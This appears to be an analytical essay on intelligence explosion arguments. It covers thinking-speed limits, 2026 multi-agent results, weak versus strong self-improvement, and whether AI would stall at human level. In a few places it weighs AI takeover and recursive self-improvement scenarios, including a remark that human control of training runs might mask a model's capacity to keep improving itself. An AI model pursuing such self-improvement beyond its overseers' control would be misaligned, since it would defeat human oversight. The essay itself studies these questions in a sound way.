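If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and the rest of the work runs at its usual pace, faster thinking can never speed up the whole project by more than 1/(1 − *p*). In a year-long project that is 90% thinking, a thousandfold speed-up cuts the thinking to about eight hours, so a millionfold speed-up can save only those eight hours more. Even at 99.9% thinking, a thousandfold gain in thinking speed makes the whole project only about five hundred times faster. By this reasoning, fast minds would transform pure mathematics long before a field like cancer medicine, where finding out how many patients survive for five years takes five years.

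However, the formula treats *p* as fixed, and a fast thinker would have good reasons to change it. It could simulate a bridge instead of building a physical model. It could spend a subjective year choosing the most informative experiment, where a human team would run twenty mediocre ones, or it could run all twenty at once if it had the laboratory space.

Vinge's case for a break with the past depends on replacing a slow process with a faster one. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, and animals adapt to many problems no faster than it works. Humans can do the trial and error in their heads by asking "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster, even though natural selection is no quicker than before. Vinge expects an equally large change from computers that run such simulations at much higher speeds.

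This is the best reply to the objection, but a simulation is only as good as what its maker already knows about the thing simulated, and that knowledge had to come from slow experiments. Engineers can simulate a bridge because people have spent centuries measuring steel and stone, but they can't yet simulate a whole patient well enough to skip the clinical trial. The speed claim is therefore strongest in subjects where the rules are fully known, such as mathematics and much of programming, and weakest where progress depends on a fact about the world that nobody has measured.

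### Whether processor speed ever drove progress

Vinge had written that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than biological hardware can, and that the resulting speed-up might make progress look vertical compared with the human phase. In September 1998, on the Extropians mailing list, Robin Hanson took this to mean that rates of progress rise with processor speed, and he raised two problems. Progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though the processors involved were brains and ran no faster. Over the last century, computer processors became vastly faster, but progress barely sped up.

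The programmer Hal Finney replied that Vinge probably didn't have such a simple relationship in mind. Simulation tools could matter little below some threshold, and total computing power in 1998 might still have been too small to count. If trends continued, computers would account for most of the world's combined human and machine computing power within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might eventually grow thousands, then millions, then billions of times.

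Hanson granted part of this for the sake of argument. He reasoned that if total computing power was what mattered, and it kept growing at its usual rate even after it dominated the economy, output might double every two years or so. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But the world economy of the 1990s took around twenty years to double, so a switch to two years would be a change of growth regime even if the growth curve never became vertical.

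Finney also suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure, since laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Some people would race ahead while others hung back, a strain he called "social shear". Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth. On this view, institutions and habits would hold back a faster mind, much as concrete and bacteria do in the earlier objection from the slow world.

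Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, had a better example of processor speed driving progress. Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next one. Sullivan doubted that they could have designed the chips of 1998 in two years without the previous generation's help, and thought that they might not have managed it at all. He expected this to give exponential growth, though, and saw no reason why it should become explosive. (How far faster machines could speed up the making of still faster ones is a matter for the section on feedback.)

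Hanson extended his argument from the speed of minds to their number in a criticism of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computer hardware took to double in performance. He added that no one would expect that time to halve if twice as many people went into hardware research the next year. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would go on forever. He still held that once AIs can influence the pace of progress, human history is no longer a guide to it.

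Vinge took part too, but he restated his thesis without committing to a rate. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and was unwilling to defend them.

Hanson's first observation shows that progress can accelerate without faster processors, but not that faster processors would fail to accelerate it. His second is more serious, though Amdahl's formula largely explains it. For most of the twentieth century, computers did arithmetic and record-keeping, while people chose the problems, had the ideas and wrote the programs. Making a small part of the work a billion times faster saves only the time that part took. Machines had never done most of the thinking by 1998, so the history up to then provides little evidence about what happens when they do.

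### The speed of present systems

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of AI agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can use tools and send messages. The agents constructed a flow that starts from rest and, under a smooth force, speeds up without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. The group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started.

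Multiplying those numbers gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years of nonstop work in less than four days. That is a ceiling, because OpenAI moved many of the agents over from other problems partway through. Almost all of it comes from the number of copies, as the amount of text they wrote shows. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. That comes to 13 million tokens per agent, or roughly ten million words. A person speaking at an ordinary pace would need about 1,100 hours to say that much, a little over half a working year. By this rough measure, each of the 10,000 agents worked about 12 times faster than speech.

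The same figures imply that each agent wrote about 41 tokens a second, but the true rate was higher if most of the agents joined late. OpenAI moved them after a smaller group had solved a related problem in about 50 hours. If that group started at the beginning and all the others joined only when it finished, each agent wrote about 95 tokens a second.

These speeds are in line with what the industry expects of its hardware. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-AgentPerf, which replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while generating text for each at a required speed. NVIDIA lists three levels for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, with target speeds of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second. These targets are requirements, so they don't show how fast the best models can run. The top level is about 90 times the speed of speech,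 and a millionfold advantage would take more than three million tokens a second.

Speech is a crude measure of thinking speed, because people think many things they never put into words and a model does a great deal of computing for each token. The comparison could be off by several times in either direction, but not by enough for models to think ten million times faster than people, as the ratio between chip and neuron speeds would suggest. A processor that takes two billion steps a second takes 50 million steps in the time a model running at 40 tokens a second needs to write one token, and it usually has many other processors working alongside it. Today's models "burn" serial speed much as Yudkowsky said an AI might have to.

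Part of the shortfall is the operators' choice. The hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and operators group sessions together so that one reading serves many of them. Larger groups produce more total text per chip but make every session slower, so a company willing to pay for the speed could run a few agents considerably faster than it runs ten thousand.

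Most of the growth in capacity so far seems likely to go into running more AI agents rather than faster ones. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI data report, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Operators could use the extra capacity to speed up each agent or to run more of them. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which gives operators a reason to serve more sessions before faster ones.

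*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Since agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Cheaper models would allow about 1.9 billion agents. Delays in building data centres could postpone this, and adding agents would not by itself shorten a task whose steps must be done in order.

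The Navier–Stokes run can't show how much calendar time AI saves, because nobody knows how long mathematicians would have taken without it. A software project from May 2026 gives a better comparison. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes translating Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. With up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once, it took 11 days, which is about 33 times faster. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work.)

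Those 11 days look a lot like an example of Amdahl's formula. In the first nine hours of commits, the agents added about 750,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. Nearly all the remaining time went on getting it to compile and pass its tests. Sorting out circular dependencies revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Some tests took more than a minute each, and others filled the disk or crashed the machine. Sumner had also forgotten to pay for a faster disk, so a single slow text search could freeze everything for minutes.

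Running many agents at once caused its own delays. Early on, the agents kept undoing one another's work by running commands that affected shared files. Giving each agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided them among four copies and banned slow or disruptive commands. Agents working on separate material would not have this problem.

The whole job took 11 days, so if the estimate of a year is right, the parts that nobody could speed up made up at most 3% of that year's work. Few projects are so easy to speed up. The translation divided neatly into 1,448 files, the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with a million checks already existed. A team that had to decide what to build, or find out what its users wanted, would have had much more slow work left.

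In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents can do much beyond saving time on work that divides well. He argues from early experiments that more agents solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He cites the example of AI research at OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold.

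The Navier–Stokes proof, in which 10,000 agents solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics, is a weaker counterexample than it seems. OpenAI gives no result for the same model working on the problem with a hundred agents, or with one, so nobody can tell how much the other thousands contributed. An earlier result on a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, is more informative. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. Even if each agent thought 12 times faster than a person, that is only about 30 working years, and mathematicians had surely spent more than that on the problem already. Speed and numbers can't explain the result unless the thinking was also good, and OpenAI started the effort because its newest model had abruptly become better at mathematics.

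## Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky's claim about self-improvement concerns work that makes the agent doing it more intelligent. The agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem added to mathematical knowledge, but finding the proof did not make them more intelligent.

### The improver and the content base

In section 3.2 of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement precise by dividing any process of improvement into an *improver* and the *content base* it works on. Self-improvement is *weak* when the improver's intelligence stays about the same and growth comes from the contents reinforcing one another. This can still achieve a great deal. Self-improvement is *strong* when improvements to the content base directly make the improver more intelligent.

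In human evolution, natural selection is the improver and hominid genes are the content base. New adaptations for intelligence and language made further designs possible and tended to make both abilities more useful. A better memory for words, for instance, is of little use until others have words too. But natural selection itself did not improve, and still worked through random variation and differential survival.

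In culture, human brains are the improver and knowledge is the content base. A change in the brain set off the growth of culture, but culture has not had time to change the brain much. Knowledge builds up because each piece makes others easier to acquire. Someone who knows algebra can learn calculus and then use it to work out the orbit of a comet, with much the same brain that people had before algebra or calculus existed.

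A seed AI's content base includes its own design. Once the AI has rewritten one of its components, it is part of the cause of that component, a condition Yudkowsky calls "self-encapsulation". Any later improvement to the AI then also improves something that produced the component, so the AI may be able to go back and do a better job. Suppose it rewrites its planning routine. Better planning might help it redesign its memory, and with a better memory it might find flaws in the planning routine that it had missed.

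| Process | Improver | Content base | Does the improver become more intelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Natural selection | Hominid genes | No |
| Human culture | Human brains | Knowledge and techniques | Very little, on Yudkowsky's account |
| Seed AI | The AI | The AI's own design and knowledge | Yes, if its changes work |

In a July 2006 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky kept the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement but softened some of the wording. He now described the growth of culture as accelerating rather than exponential, and doubted that hominid evolution had accelerated at all over the last seven million years, since hominids might simply have crossed a threshold. He withdrew the statement that the contents of a content base interact "synergetically", because the word explained no more than "magically" would. He had also written that a seed AI is strongly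 self-improving, but now said only that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

### No floor and no ceiling

It is easy to read "strong" as "fast". The 2002 paper doesn't support that reading, because its comparison with culture cuts both ways.

Culture grew quickly with a powerful improver, the human brain, working on it from the start. A seed AI would begin with a very weak improver that gets better. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can use the history of culture to show that the AI's growth will be *at least* exponential early on, or *at most* exponential later. At first the AI might improve itself far more slowly than people improved their knowledge, because its improver would be much weaker than the brain. Once that improver had grown, as the human brain did not, the AI might improve itself much faster than people improved their knowledge.

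The slow early phase of self-improvement could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose programmers contribute 100 units of improvement a year and the AI contributes one. If the AI becomes twice as good at improving itself, the total rises only from 101 to 102. After seven doublings, the AI contributes 128 units, more than the programmers. But seven doublings are not guaranteed, and we don't know how long each would take.

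Yudkowsky cautions that when an improvement to the AI's general intelligence lets it improve one of its parts, that gain may not be enough to support another round. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, the secondary effects will be small next to what the programmers do. He therefore warns against building something unintelligent and hoping it will bootstrap itself. He writes that recursive self-improvement is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to ...".

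The lack of a ceiling removes one reason to expect AI's growth to resemble that of culture, but it doesn't imply that AI would grow faster. Whether strong self-improvement would change the growth regime depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### From compiler to open-ended self-improvement

Yudkowsky describes progress toward a self-improving AI on several scales, because a system can be far along on one and barely started on another.

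One scale measures how many improvements the AI can find. The optimizing compiler is at the bottom. It applies a fixed set of routines and is finished when it has used them all. A system that searches for improvements can sometimes find more with more computing power, but it needs exponentially more power for linear gains, and it never finds a new *kind* of improvement. A system that understands programming better would usually have a long list of possible changes, most of them minor. Its programmers would usually upgrade it before it reached the end of the list, and only their upgrades would be big enough to open up new areas of design. At the top of the scale, the AI's own changes sometimes make it smart or creative enough to find improvements that it couldn't find before.

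The stages sorted by who does the improving form a separate scale. In full, it runs:

| Who drives progress | What the AI contributes |
|---|---|
| Programmers | No more than an ordinary optimizing compiler would |
| Programmers | Improvements to a handful of components, too few to speed the project up noticeably |
| Programmers, through their creativity | A significant share of the labour |
| Programmers, by a margin | The same kind of improvements as theirs, but worse or fewer |
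| Both about equally | About half the progress |
| The AI | More than the programmers |
| The AI alone | Everything needed for progress to continue |

Yudkowsky's formal list stops at the fourth row. He adds the remaining rows in prose as the obvious continuation, and says that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo.

The last row is open-ended self-improvement, in which each batch of improvements makes the AI intelligent enough to find the next. An AI could make ten thousand changes that each saved a little memory and still stop improving if none of them helped it find more.

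A compiler run on its own source code shows how a recursive process can soon stop producing improvements. The compiler comes out faster and can then compile itself again. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests that the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, with further passes soon yielding nothing. Those two gains total about 24%. The faster compiler finds the same optimizations in less time, but it cannot invent new ones.

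An AI could do better than a compiler without matching human general intelligence. Yudkowsky compares human programmers to painters with no visual cortex, who have to place one pixel at a time, because nothing in human evolution prepared the brain for reading code. An AI with a built-in sense for code might surpass people at programming while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive. It could then move up the scale of self-improvement early, if programming skill was what it had lacked. It would still need some idea of which changes to a mind make it more intelligent, which a sense for code does not provide.

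### How deep the changes must go

The definition of strong self-improvement depends on what counts as the improver, which is not obvious for human beings. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, raised a version of this problem with Yudkowsky in February 2002. Goertzel contrasted the human brain, which can learn new ways of learning while its low-level learning algorithms stay fixed, with two imaginary brains. Someone could add new neurotransmitters to the first or change how its neurons conduct signals. The second could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something else.

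Yudkowsky replied that the way the human brain changes is weak self-improvement, which he equated with learning, and that both imaginary brains match the strong form. On this reading, even learning to learn is weak self-improvement. A medical student who discovers that self-testing works better than rereading will learn everything faster from then on. But the student has only gained knowledge, which the same neurons use, and better study habits will never produce a better rule for strengthening synapses.

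Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, doubted that this marks a real difference. In the July 2006 exchange, he argued that the top level of an intelligent system may be simple and fixed, like an auctioneer who only compares bids and takes the highest. All the intelligence would then be in the levels below, and improving those could work just as well as redesigning the top. Baum also thought that people had built much of human thinking and passed it on through language, which would mean that culture has been improving thought itself all along. His examples included the axiomatic method and parts of our ability to understand other minds.

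Yudkowsky answers the auctioneer objection by saying that an AI can use its whole intelligence to improve itself, whichever level contributes most. This is a good reply, but it makes Baum's other argument harder to dismiss, because if the whole system counts as the improver, then what a person has acquired from their culture counts as part of the improver too.

Yudkowsky answers that the instructions people give one another work by pulling levers on an enormously complicated machine, the brain, which nobody designed. Telling a person to try to falsify theories instead of proving them may help that person think better, but carving the same advice on a rock does nothing. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned some human communication, picked up interesting parts of our culture but was not going to go to college. Yudkowsky adds, while admitting it sounds unfair, that nobody can make their neurons run at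 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, or make their brain a hundred times larger, just by thinking.

This shows that culture can't do without the brain, but not that the brain accounts for most of what makes people good at science. Yudkowsky himself grants that a child raised in isolation might be little more than a chimpanzee. Since a bonobo with some human culture is also limited, both brain and culture are necessary, but that leaves open which of them would bring greater gains if improved further. The point about megahertz is stronger because it concerns changes that culture has never been able to make.

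Writing and scientific institutions are the hardest cases to classify. Writing gives people a memory that doesn't fade, and journals let strangers find mistakes that an author would never have noticed. If the improver is the individual brain, these are additions to the content base and the process is weak. But if the improver is the scientific community, it became vastly more capable between 1500 and 1900 and used its new abilities to build better instruments and institutions. Yudkowsky's classification therefore holds only if the improver is the individual brain. One reason to define it that way is that no reform of the journals could change how a brain comes up with ideas. But culture and a seed AI then differ in how much of the improver can be changed, which is a matter of degree.

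Gene editing counts as strong self-improvement by any definition. If geneticists learned to produce children more intelligent than themselves, and those children became better geneticists, humans would be improving the brains that do the improving. The process would also be extremely slow. At 25 years per generation, three centuries would allow only twelve rounds, even if every child went straight into the field. Ordinary culture could easily change the world more than gene editing in that time.

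### Engelbart's tools

People had already tried to use better tools to increase their own ability to make improvements. Robin Hanson cited the best-known attempt, by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, against Yudkowsky in a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Hanson had imagined a company called UberTool, whose staff would repeatedly use their tools to improve those same tools until the company could take over the world. Hanson (2008) observed in *Engelbart as UberTool?* that Engelbart had come closer to this plan than anyone else he knew of.

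Engelbart set out the idea in a 1962 paper on using computers to augment the human intellect, then led a skilled team that pursued it for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. If tools that improve tools lead to runaway growth, this team was an ideal place for it to start, though Engelbart never suggested that the team would take over the world. But its tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

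Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough. Most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had seen a demonstration of modern software. He also asks why, if nobody finds the UberTool story plausible, a similar story about a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should be any more plausible.

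In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky replied that the tools never improved the part of the work that mattered. Cutting and pasting text is a great advance on the typewriter, but most of the labour of writing goes into having good ideas and arguments. Suppose Engelbart overestimated typing's share of that labour tenfold. A tool he expected to make writers 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive. A gain that small does little to speed up the invention of the next tool, so the feedback dies out.

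Yudkowsky also calculates how far a secret advantage would take a small group. Suppose a tool raises the group's productivity by 50%, which leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. The group becomes about 67% more productive, which is far too little to match an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. The group also depends on progress made elsewhere, as Engelbart depended on other companies to make chips. If it produces only 1% of the progress it depends on, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the total by only half a percent.

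The two explanations of the failure are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. In both, the work was too large and too widely spread for one team to speed up by itself. The disagreement is over whether AI would change this. Yudkowsky argues that software which could do the engineers' thinking would bring the outside labour into the self-improvement loop, which a mouse or a word processor cannot do. If he is right, we can learn little from Engelbart's case about AI that can replace researchers, but rather a lot about AI that only assists them.

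### The 2008 restatement and Hanson's reply

On 1 December 2008, two weeks into this debate, Yudkowsky restated the distinction in a post called *Recursive Self-Improvement*, using five levels instead of the 2002 paper's two parts. When engineers build a bridge, the bridge is the *object level* and their understanding of gravity is *knowledge*. Science, which is knowledge about how to discover things, is *metaknowledge*. The brain's algorithms are the *cognitive* level, and the *metacognitive* level is whatever built those algorithms, which for people is natural selection.

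An AI asked for a chess program would use the same levels, with its programmers in place of natural selection. But if it is asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and it uses the old method itself, it can install its own answer. The object level then becomes the metacognitive level, because the AI's product is now part of the mind that produced it. Inventing farming or science did not change human neurons in this way, and Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the difference because they can observe their knowledge but not the algorithms underneath it.

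This is a real advance on the 2002 version because it identifies where the feedback enters and allows for that feedback to fail. Yudkowsky's second example of failure, after the compiler, is EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. EURISKO improved some of the rules it used for finding rules, and the new ones made a few further changes to themselves before the process stalled.

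Hanson replied that one can describe almost any new thing either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on what one leaves out. He said that growth through one channel had opened up further channels before, and asked how different it would be for an AI's growing intelligence to give it more and better ways of changing its own architecture. By this argument, culture and tools already improve the improver. A modern engineer thinks with mathematics, notebooks and computers, so most of the improvement lies outside the engineer's neurons. Yudkowsky considered this a weak response if it meant choosing a description too coarse to show the feedback loop and then extrapolating from a past that had no such loop.

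Four days later, Yudkowsky proposed testing how much a product improves its maker by changing the product and seeing whether the maker's work speeds up or slows down. His example was Intel's engineers in 2008 having to work with computers from 1998, or receiving sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the time it took to double chip performance would change from 18 months to about 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. If so, computers helped engineers design better computers, but the feedback loop was weak. He invited anyone at Intel to correct him, and Hanson later noted that one chip expert seemed to disagree.

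Hanson also asked what separates a "tremendous" effect from a merely fractional one. Yudkowsky never gave a dividing line, and there may not be a natural one. This is more a problem for the terms "weak" and "strong" than for the argument. If the product's effect on its maker can be any size, then weak and strong are two ends of a scale, and the test can be used to place a process on it. Culture would presumably rank higher than Yudkowsky's account implies, since without writing, science would slow down by much more than a month in eighteen.

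A deeper disagreement was about what an AI would gain by rewriting itself. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that architecture was overrated, and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He went on to lead Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible, and pointed out that it would make an intelligence explosion based on better architecture less likely. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless, because a computer can store the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" without knowing anything about Paris.

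Modern language models partly support both sides. They owe much of their ability to the amount of text they train on, as Lenat might have expected, but nobody built them by typing in facts. Training also stores what a model knows and how well it reasons in the same set of numbers, called weights, which blurs the boundary between knowledge and brain that Yudkowsky relied on. If one model writes training material that makes the next model reason better, it adds to the content base and improves the future improver at once, without anyone changing the learning algorithm. This is strong self-improvement by the 2002 definition, since the improver becomes more intelligent, though it might be weak by the answer to Goertzel, who kept the low-level learning algorithm fixed. The definition is the better guide, because the argument depends on greater intelligence.

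### AI development in 2026

Yampolskiy uses "weak" and "strong" in another sense. Weak self-improvement is software tuning itself, as when a genetic algorithm adjusts a program's parameters and soon runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement is software that improves its own ability to improve and can replace its own algorithm several times. His scheme covers only software, so it excludes human culture, Yudkowsky's main example of weak self-improvement. Yampolskiy also expects a truly recursive system to keep improving, and by larger amounts over time, whereas a strongly self-improving system in Yudkowsky's sense can stall.

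Yampolskiy's distinction between direct and indirect recursive self-improvement suits present AI development well. In the *direct* form, the system makes all the modifications itself. The *indirect* form includes teams of people and AI programs that build better AI together. In 2015, Yampolskiy hesitated to call the indirect form self-improvement, because the scientists' software tools were steadily improving but the scientists themselves were no more intelligent. He knew of no working software that improved itself recursively in the full sense.

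Since then, researchers have built systems that fit parts of the description. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent, a language model together with a program that gives it tools and instructions. They let the agent rewrite that program, tested each new version on programming tasks, and kept an archive of versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. Rewriting the program is a programming task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. The researchers checked this by having the original agent make all the changes in a separate run. That run also produced better agents, but not as good as those from the full system.

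That comparison is about as close as an experiment has come to testing weak self-improvement against strong, and the strong version did better. But the language model at the centre stayed the same throughout, and a better one would have to come from outside the system. People had also chosen the model, the tasks and the rules of the search. On the scale of visible improvements, the system belongs near the stage where an AI always has more changes to try but depends on its programmers for any large gain in intelligence.

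AlphaEvolve nearly reverses this arrangement, because it changed how a model is trained but not its own way of searching. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to programs and an automatic test scores the results. The system made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. An AI thus improved the process that makes its successors. But a 100-day training run would finish only one day sooner, and the resulting model would be no more intelligent unless someone used the extra day to train it further. This matches the second row of Yudkowsky's scale, where an AI improves a handful of components and the project continues at much the same pace.

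The leading laboratories as a whole are further along. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, published in February, OpenAI (2026) reported that its staff had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. As of late 2026, models write most of the leading laboratories' code and help to train their successors, while people still direct the work. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is indirect recursive self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's terms, the improver is now a mixture of people and models, of which only the models become more intelligent with each generation.

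The share of code that AI writes is a weaker guide to the stage of self-improvement than one might expect. If models wrote 95% of a laboratory's code but people had every important idea, the laboratory would still be at the stage where the programmers' creativity drives almost all the progress. The rewrite of Bun fits this stage fairly well, since Claude wrote nearly everything but Sumner chose the goal and organized the work.

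However, creativity no longer reliably distinguishes people from models. A system that can find a new construction in fluid dynamics can presumably also produce useful ideas about training methods, which are often easier to test. This points to the next stage, where AI and people make the same kind of improvements but people are still better at it. The laboratories are probably between the previous stage and this one, closer to this one in programming and closer to the previous one in deciding what research is worth doing. Placing them more exactly would require knowing how many of the ideas that improved the latest models came from earlier models, and how much worse the latest models would have been without those ideas.

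None of these cases amounts to open-ended self-improvement. The obvious test, removing the researchers and seeing whether the models keep getting better, could mislead. People control the computers, approve the large training runs and decide which models to use, so progress might stop for lack of permission while the models were still capable of finding improvements. A laboratory that kept people in charge as a precaution could reach the point where open-ended self-improvement was possible without its published results showing it.

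## Whether AI would pause at the human level

Self-improvement would matter much less if AI reached roughly human ability and then stayed there for decades. In section 3.3 of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that this is unlikely. Part of his case depends on strong self-improvement, but his main argument is that a long pause at the human level would be a coincidence. That argument would apply even if people made all the improvements.

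### The argument from coincidence

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans are the first species on Earth intelligent enough for culture to grow rapidly.
2. The first species to pass a threshold may be only just above it, so the human level doesn't show where intelligence stops improving.
3. An AI could improve in many ways, such as through better design, more hardware or changes it makes to itself.
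4. It would stay at the human level for long only if something blocked every one of these routes at that level.
5. Nothing ties the obstacles to the human level, so this would be a remarkable coincidence.
6. Therefore AI is unlikely to stay at the human level for long.

The first two steps explain why human intelligence looks like a natural landmark even if it isn't one. Only a species that can build up science asks how intelligent it is, and the first such species will be near the level at which science became possible. Aviation had a similar landmark in 1909, when Louis Blériot made the first aeroplane flight across the English Channel in a machine barely capable of it. The flight showed that aeroplanes could now cover about 22 miles, but it gave no reason to think they would never go further.

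Yudkowsky adds that *Homo sapiens* has existed for only a short time compared with *Homo erectus*, so the record doesn't suggest that evolution has reached a ceiling. People have had much the same brains for fifty thousand years, but that is only about 2,000 generations. Even if the brain had stayed the same for much longer, this would prove little, in his view, because a limit on what evolution can do with neurons need not apply to programmers working with transistors.

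He also says that transhuman AI and "infrahuman" AI, which thinks in broadly the way people do but much less well, could each exist for a long time, but that human-equivalent AI, which he calls a "chimera", could not. A machine whose abilities all matched a person's would be odd, since by the time it could plan as well as an engineer it would probably have a far better memory and do arithmetic far faster. Its builders could also keep improving it, and any general improvement would take it out of the human range.

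The fifth step is the weakest. Suppose that progress could stall at any of a hundred levels, all equally likely. The chance of stalling within the human range is 2% if that range covers two levels, but 40% if it covers forty. A stall there would be no coincidence if the range were that wide, or if something made the human levels more likely than the others. For example, AI that learned by copying people might stop near their level, and so might AI whose developers were afraid to build anything smarter.

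The fourth step has a gap too. Even if nothing blocked its progress, AI could spend decades in the human range if that range is wide and progress is slow. Yudkowsky expects fast progress partly because of hardware. In 2002, computing power per dollar was doubling every eighteen months, a hundredfold gain every ten years, while human brains stayed as they were. But nobody knows how much intelligence a given increase in computing power produces.

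### Chalmers's extension premise

The second of Chalmers's three premises, that AI will soon lead to AI+, also covers the range from the average human to beyond the best. His argument is based on how people would have built AI, rather than on what could hold it back, as Yudkowsky's is.

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that the first AI will come from an extendible method, that people will soon be able to extend the method, and that extending it will produce AI+. The last two steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that produces the first AI is extendible.

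Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method would not produce greater intelligence. Chalmers points out that reproduction is one example, since better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer neuron by neuron is another, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. By contrast, people can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution. If the first AI is a copied brain, Chalmers expects that it would help people find an extendible method, for instance by running faster or in large groups.

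Existing AI comes from machine learning, which has proved very extendible. Developers have improved models by making them larger, training them for longer and adding reinforcement learning. They can also improve the software around a model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a contest entry that scored highly on two tests of abstract reasoning, using an open model on a few graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. This variety supports Yudkowsky's fourth step, since it is hard to see what would block so many kinds of improvement at the same level.

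Chalmers considers two objections to his premise. Humans might be about as intelligent as anything can be, or they might be at a local maximum, where no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. A local maximum is less likely when a design can vary in very many ways, and human designers can also go straight to a promising design that is quite different from existing ones, while evolution has to proceed in small steps.

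He takes deliberate restraint, one of his "defeaters", more seriously. If a treaty held AI at roughly the human level, the pause would not be a coincidence, so Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to think such a treaty would fail.

Chalmers allows decades for this step, so if AI stayed in the human range for twenty years, that would satisfy his extension premise but count against Yudkowsky's conclusion. The long timescale makes the premise easier to defend but less informative about whether passing through the human range would feel like a break.

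### Models that learn from people

Language models pose a problem that neither argument addresses. One might expect a model that learned to predict human writing perfectly to write as people do, mistakes included, and then stop improving. That would keep AI at the level of the people whose writing it learned from, which would contradict the fifth step.

However, predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A chemist who reports the melting point of a new compound has measured it, but a model that predicts the number has to work it out. A model also learns from millions of authors, while no person has read the textbooks of every subject.

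Developers can also add training that doesn't imitate people. The version of the Go program AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017 had learned partly from human games. That October, AlphaGo's makers revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that this version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games.

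A program can learn Go from millions of games without human judgement because the rules decide who won. Mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a formal proof. But no rule decides whether a history essay is insightful, so a model learning to write one has to rely on human examples and judgement. The argument that AI would pause at the human level is much stronger for tasks of this kind.

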